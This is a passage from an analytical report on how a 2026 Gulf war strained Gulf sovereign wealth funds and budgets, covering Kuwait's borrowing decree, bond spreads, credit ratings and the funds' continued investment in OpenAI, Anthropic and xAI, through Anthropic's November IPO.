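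The first limit matters more to foreign companies that want Kuwaiti money. It lets the government take roughly what the fund earns, which the fund would otherwise reinvest, mostly abroad. Kuwait could borrow up to that limit every year until it reached the overall cap, and KIA might not have to sell any foreign shares, but it would have much less to spend on new ones. Diego López, the founder of Global SWF, had told Semafor in April that governments might use KIA and ADIA to support their budgets and that the two funds might then slow their investments in private markets.

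The decree only permits the government to borrow, but Arab News' *Kuwaiti government to borrow from Future Generations Fund* (2026) reported that it "is set to" do so. Kuwait previously drew on the fund after Iraq invaded in 1990. Mohammed Ramadan, a former adviser to the finance minister, told Alhurra that the new element was a formal mechanism for loans, which the country needed because the General Reserve Fund "has become weak".

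In the memorandum accompanying the decree, officials said they aimed to balance the state's present needs against protecting the fund's assets for future generations. That amounts to a general promise not to run down the fund, and it covers foreign holdings only because most of the fund is abroad. It is less specific than the assurances Emirati and Saudi officials gave about the United States, but Kuwait had no large pledge to Washington to defend.

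### How well the official's description fits

Qatar fits the description of a review by the Financial Times' unnamed official fairly well. It had a large American pledge, a prominent sports sponsorship and a sudden loss of income. Its foreign ministry also confirmed that the government had taken "precautionary measures" at the start of the crisis, and the official used the same word, "precautionary", for the review. The resemblance is suggestive, but the confirmed measures were cuts to the running costs of government bodies, which a finance ministry can order without QIA reconsidering any investment.

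Kuwait fits less well on the details. It had few pledges to reverse, and a review of sponsorship deals would have saved it almost nothing. It could usefully reconsider how much of KIA's income to spend at home, and it changed the law on that question six months into the war. The drafting must have begun before September, though perhaps long after March, and a government with deficits this large might have wanted the change anyway.

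Qatar and Kuwait had to cover their losses while the strait was still partly closed, rather than after the war as the official had expected governments to do. They started with spending cuts, debt and cash reserves, which disturb foreign investments least. A government would probably do this whether or not it had reviewed its options, so these choices don't show whether either country held a review.

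## How lenders, rating agencies and analysts read the signals

Investors who had lent to Gulf governments or managed money for Gulf funds had to decide in March how seriously to take the reports of a review. Their trades ought to be better evidence of their views than commentary, because mistakes would cost them money. But war news and oil prices were moving the same markets on the same days, so it is hard to tell which trades were responses to the reports.

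### Market prices around 5 and 11 March

Lenders judge a government bond largely by its spread, the extra yield it pays over a safe benchmark such as a US Treasury bond. In the week to 5 March, the day of the FT's report, the spread on an Emirati dollar bond maturing in 2035 did not change. Galletto, Asif and colleagues (2026), in *EM Update*, report that the spread rose 2 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) on a similar Saudi bond and 10 on a Bahraini one. GlobalCapital's *Gulf sovereigns' new bondholders are sticking around* (2026) attributes the calm to a change in who owns these bonds, since many investors no longer treat the Gulf as an emerging market.

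The cost of insuring Gulf debt against default rose more noticeably. In the first ten days of the war it went up by 13 basis points a year for Abu Dhabi and 12 for Saudi Arabia, according to EnterpriseAM's *GCC debt markets hit the brakes as geopolitical risk spikes* (2026). Edmonds (2026), in *Fixed Income Monthly Report*, gives the change between 16 February and 16 March as 50 percent for Abu Dhabi and only 13 percent for Saudi Arabia, and suggests that traders favoured the bigger oil producer. Much of that gap probably comes from the starting points. A rise of 13 basis points is 50 percent of 26, while a rise of 12 is 13 percent of about 92. (The two sources cover different dates, so this is only a rough comparison.)

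Neither report coincided with the worst trading in Gulf bonds. *S&P affirms ratings across GCC sovereigns and emirates* (Kim, 2026) includes a note from the trading desk of the Japanese bank MUFG. The desk identified Monday 2 March and Monday 9 March as the worst days so far and blamed fear of escalation over the weekends. On 12 March, the day after Reuters published its interview, spreads on short- and medium-term Gulf bonds narrowed. They widened again on 13 March, when the desk's clients were trading about a quarter of their normal volume.

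News of a review could move these bonds in either direction. A review could mean that a government is short of money, which is bad for its lenders, but a government that invests less abroad also has more cash to repay them.

Gulf share prices closely followed news of the war. On 5 March Dubai's index fell 1.3 percent and Abu Dhabi's 2.2 percent, while Saudi shares rose 0.8 percent with the oil price, according to Business Recorder's *Most Gulf bourses end higher; UAE shares extend losses* (2026). The Emirati exchanges had reopened the day before, after Iranian attacks closed them for two days. Dubai's index gained 2 percent on 10 March because Trump had said the war could end soon (Business Recorder, *Most Gulf equities gain*, 2026).

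Dubai's stock market lost 2.4 percent on 11 March as drones fell near the city's main airport. Reports differ on how far Abu Dhabi's market fell that day. *Dubai drags Gulf markets lower as Iran war weighs* (2026), a Reuters report in The Financial Express, gives a fall of 0.3 percent, while *UAE stock markets lose early gains, close in red* (Reddy, 2026) gives 1.3 percent at the close.

The ten-year US Treasury yield rose by 7 basis points to 4.21 percent on 11 March. Heavy Gulf selling of Treasuries would push up yields, but Briefing.com's *Bond Market Update* lists ordinary causes, including higher oil prices, inflation data that offered no relief and weak demand at a $39 billion sale of ten-year notes. Reuters' *Yields gain as oil rally dims hopes for Fed rate cuts* (2026) also attributes that day's rise in two-year yields to oil and inflation fears. Between 27 February and 13 March,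 according to Edmonds, the ten-year yield rose by more than 52 basis points in Britain and 32 in the United States. The larger rise in Britain is hard to explain by Gulf money leaving the United States.

BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, lost 7.1 percent of its market value on 6 March. The Catalan newspaper Ara (2026) attributes the fall to limits BlackRock had just placed on withdrawals from a $26 billion private credit fund, which lends directly to companies. Bloomberg's *BlackRock $26 Billion Private Credit Fund Limits Withdrawals* (2026) reports that investors had asked for about $1.2 billion back and would get about $620 million. The fall came the day after the FT's report, so it could easily be mistaken for a reaction to it.

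Shares in other large managers had also fallen before the FT's report. On 4 March Bloomberg's *Private Market Titans Warn of Pain as Credit Cracks Widen* (2026) said they were having their worst start to a year in more than a decade. Fortune (2026) dated the sell-off to September 2025 and put the losses from the peak at 41 percent for Apollo, 46 percent for Blackstone and 48 percent each for KKR and Ares.

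No one can tie any of these moves in Gulf bonds, Gulf shares, Treasuries or asset managers to the reports of a review. Some traders may have acted on the reports, but any effect was too small to identify.

### The UAE bond sale at 16 basis points

Arab Center Washington DC cites a bond sale as evidence that the UAE could still borrow cheaply. In March the country sold bonds at 16 basis points over comparable US Treasuries, a spread the centre associates with the world's safest borrowers.

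Lenders can turn a spread into a rough probability of default. Suppose they expect to recover 40 percent of their money if the government defaults, a common assumption, and so to lose 60 percent. If the spread exactly compensates them for the expected loss, then:

yearly probability of default = 0.16 percent ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.27 percent

That is about a 1 in 375 chance of default each year, or 1.3 percent over the nearly five years until the longer of the two bonds matures. Taken at face value, this means lenders thought a default very unlikely even while missiles were landing in the country.

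However, the spread is a poor measure of default risk here, because the UAE sold these bonds in its own currency, which it can always create to repay them. Buyers also had to consider whether the dirham would keep its fixed rate to the dollar and how easily they could resell the bonds. The sale was a scheduled auction of 1.1 billion dirhams (about $300 million), the first since the war began, according to the UAE Ministry of Finance's *Monthly Newsletter* (2026). Primary dealers, the banks that bid at government auctions, offered 4.85 billion dirhams, or 4.4 times the amount on sale, the state news agency WAM reported.

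The other dirham sales of early 2026 show that these spreads are only loosely related to default risk. The January figures are from Mid-East.Info (2026), and those for February and April are from Aletihad (2026), an Abu Dhabi newspaper. Some of the securities were sukuk, or Islamic bonds.

| Sale | Maturity and yield | Spread over US Treasuries |
|---|---|---|
| January | October 2027, 3.66%; January 2031, 3.90% | Up to 9 basis points |
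| February | Seven-year sukuk | Below zero |
| March | September 2027, 3.73%; January 2031, 3.85% | Up to 16 basis points |
| April | October 2027, 3.92%; February 2033, 4.13% | 23 and 10 basis points |

In February the UAE borrowed more cheaply than the United States. The formula above would give it a negative probability of default, which is impossible, so something other than default risk must move these spreads by at least a few basis points. The spread's rise from 9 to 16 basis points between January and March may reflect the war, but it is small. On bonds maturing in January 2031, the UAE paid a slightly lower yield in March than in January.

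Dollar bonds are a harder test of investor confidence than dirham bonds, because foreign investors buy them and the UAE cannot create dollars. Two days before the war, Abu Dhabi was selling five- and ten-year dollar bonds at spreads of 20 and 25 basis points, according to MUFG (2026). On 16 March, Khaleej Times' *UAE dirham T-bonds draw strong demand as investors seek stability* (2026) presented the dirham auction as a sign of investor confidence. Spreads on existing Abu Dhabi and Qatari dollar bonds widened by about 7 basis points the same day, according to MUFG's trading note that day (2026).

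By then Gulf borrowers had almost stopped offering new dollar bonds to the public. Bond sales across the GCC came to $1.7 billion in March, less than a third of what they were a year earlier (EnterpriseAM's *The region's credit cracks are widening*). By the end of the month, spreads on Gulf dollar debt were at their highest in five years, though still below pandemic levels, according to a Fitch Ratings note reported by Zawya. Arab Center Washington DC's claim that borrowing costs had "risen only modestly" is fair for the strongest governments but understates the rise across the market as a whole.

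The strongest governments could still raise large sums privately. In the first half of April, Abu Dhabi sold $4.5 billion of dollar bonds directly to selected investors, Qatar $3 billion and Kuwait $2 billion. The FT reported that borrowing costs in the public market could be more uncertain (reposted by Bumfrey, 2026, in *Gulf states turn to private deals in $10bn wartime borrowing spree*). Abu Dhabi's borrowing was 15 times the size of the March dirham auction, and is much better evidence that the emirate could borrow.

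The public market recovered after the ceasefire. The spread on an index of Gulf sukuk fell from around 100 basis points on 23 March to 67 on 15 June, close to its pre-war level, according to Arab News' *GCC investment-grade debt spreads return to pre-war levels, Fitch says* (2026). Lenders reacted little when fighting resumed. MUFG (2026) noted on 2 September that Gulf spreads were only 1 or 2 basis points wider on the day and that investors were busy with new Saudi sukuk.

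### Credit ratings and the assumption of a short war

The rating agency S&P affirmed Abu Dhabi's AA rating, its third-highest grade, on 6 March, the day after the FT's report. It expected the war and the threat to the UAE's infrastructure to "recede after a few weeks", according to The National (2026). S&P had just raised its forecast for the average oil price in 2026 from $60 to $65 a barrel, and by 9 March oil was at $105.

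S&P Global Ratings (2026) affirmed Kuwait's rating on 18 March, again expecting the war to recede within weeks. By May, S&P Global Ratings (2026) instead assumed that disruption in the Strait of Hormuz would ease only in the second half of the year. Kuwait and Qatar both kept their ratings. In September, two months after the truce had broken down, S&P again affirmed its ratings on Abu Dhabi and the UAE with a stable outlook, Reddy (2026) reported in *S&P affirms 'AA/A-1+' ratings on Abu Dhabi, UAE; outlook stable*.

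The agency was therefore wrong about the length of the war, but this did not change its ratings. Abu Dhabi's savings are so large compared with its debts that it could lose months of income and still repay its lenders easily. Fitch also kept Abu Dhabi at AA in the spring, though it expected the emirate's economy to shrink by about 1 percent in 2026, according to The National (2026).

These ratings are opinions about whether a government will repay its debts, though they are often cited as a sign that Gulf investment plans were safe. Abu Dhabi could abandon its entire pledge to invest in the United States and still make every bond payment. Keeping the money might even make it a slightly safer borrower.

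Bahrain had far less to fall back on. On 17 April Moody's changed its outlook for the country from stable to negative, meaning a downgrade had become more likely (Cabral, *Moody's changes Bahrain and Iraq's outlook to negative over war fallout*, 2026). According to Zawya, nearly all of Bahrain's crude exports go through the Strait of Hormuz, oil and gas provide about half of government revenue, and its public finances and currency reserves were already weak. Bahrain is not one of the four largest Gulf economies, so the decision does not show which three states were conducting reviews. By late July Moody's had a negative outlook for governments across the Middle East and North Africa (Middle East Insurance Review, *MENA:2026 outlook turns negative as conflict weakens regional credit conditions*, 2026).

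### What analysts predicted

Economists were cutting their growth forecasts when the first stories about a review came out. JPMorgan made its deepest cut for the UAE, but thought oil and gas could recover later in the year if the war was short enough. Oxford Economics cut its growth forecast for the Gulf economies by 1.8 percentage points in mid-March, DW reported, but still expected them to grow. Two weeks later, it expected a contraction. Mid-March comments on the funds were therefore based on forecasts that soon looked much too optimistic.

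Jahangir Aka told Mills and colleagues that he expected the funds to slow new commitments before selling anything. He argued that foreign assets help a government at war because they keep earning income when the domestic economy cannot, and they spread risk beyond the region. Before selling any, he said, a fund would consider whether the money would achieve more at home.

Diego López of Global SWF also expected overseas investment to slow if the war continued for long. He told Semafor in April that some funds might instead support airlines and other damaged industries or finance domestic arms companies, such as EDGE in the UAE. But he thought some funds might invest faster, buying assets that the crisis had made cheap. PIF had done this in the pandemic, and he considered Mubadala well placed to do it in 2026.

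Tim Callen was the least worried. He told DW that most of the funds were healthy, so he did not expect a big effect on their overseas strategies "at this stage", though a longer war could change that. He and López differed mainly in emphasis, since both thought the outcome depended on how long the war lasted.

Rachel Ziemba described some investment pledges to the United States as "signals of intent". If those pledges were never spending plans, a fund could invest as it had before the war and still fall far short of its pledge, without any government deciding to cut anything. A review would then have little to reverse. She also suggested that governments might call on the funds at home, for example to keep empty hotels in business.

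Aka was right that the funds would not rush to sell, but the slowdown he thought possible did not appear in the first deal totals. Fortune reported that Gulf funds had increased their dealmaking between March and May, "defying expectations", and that most of the money went to developed markets. This is a weak test of his prediction, because funds had negotiated many of those deals before the war.

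The long war that Callen and López had warned about came when fighting resumed in July. López's suggestion that governments might use KIA to support their budgets also looks right, since Kuwait changed its law in September to allow this. Nothing has contradicted Ziemba's view, but it is hard to test because the pledges have no yearly targets.

### Why a sell-off was unlikely

Arab Center Washington DC's first argument against a sell-off is that the funds could not sell their property and private companies quickly without taking a loss. A buyer needs months to inspect a company and agree terms, so a seller with only weeks must offer a discount for the risk of skipping that work.

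Suppose a government needs $1 billion for two years. If its fund raises the money by quickly selling a private stake at a hypothetical 15 percent discount, it gives up assets worth $1.18 billion and loses about $180 million. If the government borrows at 5.37 percent, the yield on a broad index of the region's bonds in late March, it pays about $107 million in interest, and the fund keeps the stake and any income from it. The strongest Gulf governments would pay less than the index yield. Borrowing would cost more than selling if the government needed the money for much longer or if lenders demanded far higher rates.

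The argument is weaker for listed shares and Treasuries, which are much easier to sell. The Gulf funds own plenty of both, so they could have raised a lot of cash without a fire sale. They had little reason to do so while their governments could borrow and had reserves to use first.

The UAE probably drew on its reserves. The central bank's foreign currency reserves fell by 9 percent in March to $277 billion, according to Fitch Ratings (2026), a drop of about $27 billion. That is more than the five biggest Gulf spenders invested from March to May. Anyone looking for signs of strain only in the sovereign funds would have missed it. Fitch still thought that the reserves and ADIA's assets provided ample protection, and did not see the talks about a dollar swap line as a sign of stress.

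A threat to sell Treasuries would also have given the Gulf states little influence over Washington. Arab Center Washington DC's figures for holdings of US Treasury securities, 2 to 3 percent for the Gulf states and 13 percent for Japan, make sense only as shares of what foreigners own. Japan has roughly $1.2 trillion of Treasuries, which is 13 percent of the $9 trillion or so in foreign hands but only about 4 percent of the whole market. On that basis the Gulf states own between $180 billion and $280 billion, less than 1 percent of the market. (They may own more through accounts in London or other financial centres, which official statistics can attribute to the wrong country.)

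The US government sold $39 billion of ten-year notes on 11 March. Demand was weak and oil prices were rising, but the yield went up by only 7 basis points. If the Gulf states had sold all their US government bonds, investors would have had to absorb as much debt as in five to seven such auctions. Selling them all in a week would probably have raised American borrowing costs for a while, but it would also have lowered the price the Gulf states got for the bonds.

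Gulf sovereign funds have more influence over the American firms that depend on their money. At the Milken Institute's conference in Los Angeles in early May, private markets executives repeatedly asked Camilla Languille, who runs Mubadala's private equity investments, whether the money would keep coming. "The strategy does not change," she said, according to Bloomberg's *Iran War Tests Wall Street Firms' Addiction to Mideast Money* (2026). A Gulf investor could hurt such a firm by declining to invest in its next fund, without selling anything or breaking a contract.

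## Gulf money in American AI companies after March 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI build AI models that need vast numbers of chips, and they cover much of the cost by selling new shares to investors. Gulf funds owned shares in all three companies before the war, so a cut in Gulf investment could have hurt the companies quickly.

### Gulf stakes before the war

MGX, the Abu Dhabi technology investor, had backed all three. Abu Dhabi conceived the firm in 2023, and by February 2026 it was working towards more than $100 billion in assets, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). It bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, as Finance Middle East's *OpenAI Discusses $50B Investment with GCC Investors* notes. On 12 February 2026 GIC (2026), Singapore's sovereign fund, announced a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic, which MGX helped to lead.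 (In a funding round, a private company sells new shares to invited investors. Those who lead it usually negotiate the price and buy some of the larger blocks.)

QIA also bought shares in that Anthropic round, having first invested in the company in September 2025. It had held a stake in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, since December 2024. According to Hancock (2026), in *The Gulf states are betting big on AI*, Oman's sovereign fund and Saudi prince Alwaleed bin Talal's company, Kingdom Holding, had also been xAI investors since then.

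The clearest figure is the $3 billion that Humain, the AI company of Saudi Arabia's PIF, invested in xAI in February 2026. That was 15 percent of a $20 billion round in which MGX also took part. Musk's rocket company SpaceX merged with xAI soon afterwards, and Humain's stake became SpaceX shares.

Gulf funds were paying for data centres as well. MGX was a strategic partner in Stargate, a venture with OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Stargate's $500 billion target is for the whole venture and doesn't show MGX's share. MGX and KIA both backed the AI Infrastructure Partnership, which was buying a controlling stake in Aligned Data Centers at a valuation of about $40 billion, according to the CFA Institute. In 2025 Mubadala joined a $1.4 billion round for Crusoe, an American company that builds AI infrastructure.

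### What the $66 billion counts

Gulf News' *Sovereign wealth funds pour $66 billion into AI* takes its headline figure from Global SWF's annual report. The figure covers what sovereign-owned investors worldwide, including public pension funds, put into AI and digitalisation in 2025, so it does not measure Gulf money alone. Mubadala accounted for $12.9 billion, KIA for $6 billion and QIA for $4 billion, together about 35 percent of the total.

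The $66 billion covers other digital investments as well as AI, including data centres. Global SWF says that state-owned investors put $21 billion into AI over the past six years, which would be less than a third of the $66 billion even if they had spent it all in 2025. The line between AI and data centres is blurred, since AI companies run their models in them, but where it is drawn makes a large difference to the AI total. EnterpriseAM attributes only $4.9 billion of Mubadala's 2025 spending to AI.

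Gulf funds supplied $13.4 billion of the six-year AI total, or 63 percent, according to The Times Kuwait's *Kuwait invests $9bn in AI and digital sectors*. That made them the largest state investors in AI, though they averaged little more than $2 billion a year. It is unclear whether the $13.4 billion includes MGX's investments.

The figures for individual funds are also uncertain. The Times Kuwait treats KIA's $6 billion in digital investment as a five-year total, while EnterpriseAM puts KIA's total investment in 2025 at $6.5 billion. Either nearly all of KIA's investment that year was digital, or the $6 billion covers a longer period.

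According to a note under Winston Ma's April article in Semafor, the UAE alone has put $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since the start of 2024. That is seven times Global SWF's six-year figure for all state investors, and probably includes announced projects at their full value. Global SWF's deal totals leave out the shares that state investors already own in the seven biggest American technology companies, worth an estimated $2.2 trillion (Reuters, 2026).

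### Patterson's argument

Rebecca Patterson's *Disappearing Gulf Capital* made the fullest case that the war could leave American AI companies short of money. Patterson is a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and wrote the article in the spring, after PIF confirmed that it would stop funding LIV Golf.

Her argument starts with the war's strain on Gulf budgets, including repair costs. The consultancy Rystad Energy estimated in mid-April that repairing energy facilities alone would cost more than $25 billion.

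Patterson reasoned that governments would therefore keep more capital at home, at least in the near term. She did not expect Gulf investment in the United States to stop, because the region normally earns more abroad than it spends there and has to invest the difference somewhere. But she worried that even a reduction in 2026 could hurt. She mentioned LIV Golf and the cancelled gift to the Metropolitan Opera as early signs, though neither has much to do with AI.

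She also saw no equally large investor ready to replace the Gulf. The Gulf had in effect replaced China, whose direct investment in the United States fell from more than $55 billion in 2016 to about $3.8 billion in 2025, while Gulf funds became the main sovereign source of money. The next candidates, such as Japan, Norway and Singapore, either have different investment strategies or have less money than the Gulf funds combined.

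If AI companies could not raise enough from other investors, they would have to borrow more, and Patterson thought shareholders would dislike that. Her example is Meta, which issued $30 billion of debt in October 2025 and whose shares fell by more than 20 percent in a week. A few technology companies make up a large part of the American stock market, so similar falls could pull down the whole market and make consumers less confident.

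One problem is that the argument mixes two kinds of company. Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon have large profits, can borrow easily and don't depend on selling new shares to Gulf funds. OpenAI and Anthropic did depend on outside investors, but in the spring neither had publicly traded shares that could fall.

Trouble at OpenAI could still have spread to listed companies, because OpenAI buys so much from them. In late April, a report that OpenAI had missed its revenue targets unsettled technology and chip shares, according to CNBC. So the last part of Patterson's argument is plausible, though investors might react to weak sales long before they noticed a shortage of Gulf money.

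### Selby's estimate of a quarter

Jack Selby, managing director of Thiel Capital, which invests the fortune of the technology billionaire Peter Thiel, told CNBC the same week that Middle Eastern investors account for roughly a quarter of the money committed worldwide to AI over the next five years. He said about half of their share is for data centres in the region, and warned that they might cancel some of their commitments if the war dragged on.

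CNBC published no calculation or source for the estimate. The Circuit's *Thiel's Selby says Mideast may reach one-quarter of AI spending* (2026) reported it as the Middle East's possible share of global spending on AI infrastructure. That is a different quantity, because it could include Microsoft's spending on its own data centres in the UAE and exclude MGX's purchases of shares in San Francisco companies.

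The one-quarter share looks too high as a forecast of actual spending, based on a rough calculation. Selby said the biggest technology companies were expected to spend more than $700 billion in 2026. At that pace they would spend $3.5 trillion in five years, a quarter of which is $875 billion, or $175 billion a year. In 2025 the seven big Gulf funds invested $119 billion in total, including in video games and property.

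Selby may have counted the Gulf's 2025 pledges at face value. Half of the UAE's ten-year, $1.4 trillion pledge to the United States would be $700 billion, or 80 percent of his $875 billion figure. This is a guess about his method, but it is hard to see where else so large a figure could come from. If the guess is right, much of the money at risk was never under contract.

Selby also had a commercial interest, as he was launching a second fund at his Arizona venture firm, which looks for technology companies outside the crowded markets of California, New York and Massachusetts. His more modest claim, that investors had underrated the Gulf's importance to AI, does not depend on the quarter and may well be true.

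Ma argued the opposite in April, saying that Gulf funds would keep their AI commitments. He cited Brookfield's confirmation of its partnership with QIA and the UAE foreign ministry's "no change" statement, though the statement was too general to support his argument much. Most of Ma's case concerns data centres inside the Gulf, which he thinks governments regard as essential infrastructure. If so, American companies had less reason to feel safe, because a government short of money would protect its own data centres before its shares in OpenAI.

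### The deals before and after 11 March

Humain's $3 billion is the only disclosed Gulf sum in the main deals.

| Deal | Gulf investors | Size of the whole deal | Gulf sum | Before or after 11 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI round, February | Humain, MGX | $20 billion | $3 billion from Humain; MGX's unknown | Before |
| Anthropic round, 12 February | MGX, QIA | $30 billion | Unknown | Before |
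| OpenAI round, 31 March | MGX | $122 billion | Unknown, but under $9 billion | Completed after; talks began in January |
| Anthropic round, 28 May | MGX, QIA | $65 billion | Unknown | After |
| Helix, June | KIA | More than $10 billion | Unknown | Launched after; start of talks unknown |

OpenAI's funding round was the first real test. In January its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met investors in the Middle East, including leading Abu Dhabi funds. Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Altman Meets Mideast Investors for $50 Billion Round* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted to raise $50 billion or more in total. CNBC later wrote that the company had reportedly sought the $50 billion from the region's funds, which greatly overstated its dependence on the Gulf.

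On 24 March, nearly two weeks after the UAE's statement, OpenAI named MGX as one of five firms that would lead about $10 billion more of its financing. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, confirmed on television that it was asking investors for the extra money, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026). A week later the company closed the round with $122 billion in commitments, at a valuation of $852 billion (OpenAI, 2026).

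MGX provided a small part of OpenAI's $122 billion round. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that Amazon had agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each. That leaves $12 billion, of which more than $3 billion came from individuals who invested through their banks. MGX and over 20 other named investors provided the rest, less than $9 billion. Even the full $9 billion would have bought about 1 percent of OpenAI.

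Amazon will pay $35 billion of its share only if OpenAI goes public or reaches a technological milestone. Without that money, the round still came to $87 billion, above the $50 billion OpenAI had wanted in January. MGX was the only Gulf investor that OpenAI named. The war may have discouraged others, or OpenAI may have needed them less once three companies had offered $110 billion.

The OpenAI deal is modest evidence for the UAE's statement. Abu Dhabi was already talking to OpenAI before the war, and MGX went ahead with the deal 20 days after the foreign ministry said that plans had not changed. One would expect this if the ministry was telling the truth, though an investor this far into negotiations might have gone ahead anyway.

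### Anthropic's May round and QIA

Anthropic's $65 billion round is better evidence about decisions made during the war. It closed on 28 May, three months after the first air strikes, and the company had completed its previous round only in February. MGX co-led the February round. For the May round, Anthropic (2026) named it among 18 "significant investors", below the ten firms that led or co-led. MGX may have taken a smaller share of the May round, but that round was more than twice as large, so MGX could still have invested more money.

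Anthropic did not name QIA in its list of investors, but the fund announced its own purchase that day, without giving a sum. QIA (2026) said it had increased its investment and that this was its third consecutive round. Zawya ran a similar headline, *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. QIA's omission from the list suggests that it paid less than the listed investors, though there could be other reasons.

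Cloud companies had already promised $15 billion of the $65 billion, so $50 billion came from other investors. Split equally among the 31 others that Anthropic named, that would be about $1.6 billion each. Lead investors usually pay more than the average, so MGX and QIA may each have paid less.

Both funds already owned Anthropic shares and had reason to buy more to avoid dilution. The new shares made up 6.7 percent of the company ($65 billion out of $965 billion), so an investor who bought none would see its stake shrink by that proportion. A fund with 1 percent of Anthropic had to spend $650 million to stay at 1 percent. QIA's statement that it had "increased" its investment is true whether its percentage rose or fell.

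QIA still made this purchase in the same quarter that Qatar's budget deficit doubled. Patterson had expected budget strain to keep capital at home, and Qatar should have been one of the first places where that happened. The government's borrowing and other savings probably let QIA keep investing for a time. If those ran low, the fund might decide differently next time.

### KIA and Helix

Kuwait exported no crude oil in April, but its sovereign fund, KIA, made a new AI commitment in June. It joined Nvidia, the American investment firm KKR and the American power producer Vistra to launch Helix Digital Infrastructure. The company will build large-scale AI infrastructure under Adam Selipsky, the former head of Amazon's cloud business. Helix started with more than $10 billion in committed capital, according to The Middle East Observer's *Kuwait Joins Global Race to Finance AI Infrastructure*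 (2026).

The $10 billion figure covers the whole venture, and KIA's share could be anything from a token sum to most of it. Even the full $10 billion would be about 1 percent of KIA's assets. Investors in such ventures also tend to pay in stages as projects need the money, so KIA may have paid very little into Helix in 2026.

The four partners could easily have negotiated for months, perhaps since before the war, but KIA could still have delayed the launch or dropped out. It did neither, which is evidence against a general retreat from AI. This is stronger evidence than MGX's purchases because the war had reduced Kuwait's income much more than the UAE's.

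### What the AI companies said

OpenAI and Anthropic mentioned neither the war nor Gulf budgets when they announced their funding rounds. OpenAI listed MGX in a passage headed "Deep conviction across global capital". Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said the money would help meet "historic demand". Humain called itself a "significant" minority shareholder in xAI.

The lack of public concern is weak evidence, because a company selling shares has no reason to point out that some of its investors might run short of money. Both companies' decision to name MGX is a little more informative, because they evidently did not think its name would put off other investors, even when newspapers were reporting doubts about Gulf money.

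### Anthropic's share sale in November

Anthropic went public in November, raising $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic raises $81bn in record IPO* (2026). When it began marketing the shares on 10 November, it offered 825 million at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised $58 billion to $64 billion. Strong demand let it raise about $17 billion more than the top of that range, an extra amount nearly six times what Humain had put into xAI.

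EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026) reported that seven technology companies would buy another $26 billion of shares privately. Anthropic estimated that it would keep about $117 billion from the two sales after fees, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. (This is more than $81 billion and $26 billion combined, presumably because the banks running the public sale used the customary option to sell extra shares.)

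Anthropic thus raised almost as much in one month as the seven big Gulf funds had invested in all of 2025.

Some of the money replaced an earlier commitment. Google paid about $10 billion for shares, which halved the $20 billion of further financing it had agreed to offer Anthropic on certain conditions. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers loans to help pay for it, bought about $1 billion of shares. Much of what the two companies invest may therefore return to them as payment for computing.

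### How Patterson's argument held up

Patterson was right that budgets were strained, above all in Qatar and Kuwait. She warned that, as a result, a modest retreat from investing abroad "could be underway", but this did not happen in AI during the first half of 2026. MGX, QIA and KIA all made new investments, and Global SWF (2026) counted a record $53.9 billion of deals by Gulf funds. Almost half of that money went to the United States, and technology was the most popular sector.

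Because the Gulf funds did not withdraw, the rest of Patterson's argument was never properly tested, and nobody knows how OpenAI's investors would have reacted in March if MGX had pulled out. Patterson looked mainly for another group of sovereign funds that could replace the Gulf's, and she may be right that there is none. But OpenAI raised $110 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, and Anthropic turned to the stock market and its suppliers. With so much money available elsewhere, the withdrawal of MGX and QIA would have embarrassed both companies, but they could probably have managed without the two funds.

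This reassurance applies mainly to the largest AI companies. A start-up too small to go public, and that Amazon has no reason to finance, would find a Gulf investor much harder to replace. A fund manager who relies on Gulf money to invest in AI would have the same difficulty.

Money from suppliers is also more exposed to a fall in demand for AI than Gulf money is. If demand fell, Nvidia, Google and Broadcom would lose sales and their shares in AI companies would lose value, so they would have less to invest just when those companies needed help. Gulf funds depend on oil and gas, so their bad years need not coincide with bad years for AI. An AI company is safer with both kinds of investor than with only one, which is a reason to think Gulf money was worth more to OpenAI and Anthropic than its size suggests.

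Little evidence suggests that a shortage of Gulf money forced AI companies into debt. OpenAI had not used its credit line of about $4.7 billion when it closed its March funding round. Anthropic had access to loans from Broadcom, but no evidence connects them to the war. Borrowing by the larger technology companies would be hard to interpret, because Meta was already borrowing tens of billions of dollars before the war started.

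Share prices also did not behave as Patterson feared. Anthropic's shares rose sharply on their first day of trading despite worries about an AI bubble, according to Arab News' *Anthropic surges in market debut after biggest IPO on record* (2026). They closed the next day at $88.91, 7 percent above the offer price of $83. The shares could still fall after those two days, but the sale is strong evidence that investors would still buy AI shares nearly nine months into the war.

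### The size of the Gulf stakes

Outsiders know far more about American companies' stakes in Anthropic than about those of Gulf funds. Court documents put Google's stake at about 14 percent, and estimates based on Amazon's public filings valued Amazon's stake at $135 billion to $160 billion in early June, according to Fortune (2026). No comparable figures are available for MGX or QIA.

Fitzgerald (2026) had good reason for the title *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic was worth $380 billion when MGX helped to lead the February round. Allowing for shares issued later, $1 billion invested in that round would have been worth roughly $3 billion at the price of the November sale. The size of MGX's investment is unknown. It would have gained about $1 billion if it had invested $500 million, or about $10 billion if it had invested $5 billion.

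Large investors generally have to report their American-listed shares to US regulators after each quarter. The reports for the end of 2026 are due in February 2027 and could show Gulf holdings in Anthropic, though a fund that invests through an outside manager or a separate company may be hard to identify. It is unclear whether any Gulf fund bought shares in the public sale.

Even exact figures would not show how much the funds had planned to invest before the war. If QIA had planned to put $3 billion into Anthropic's May round, for example, and cut this to $1 billion after a review, its announcement could have been identical.

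## American AI data centres in the Gulf after March 2026

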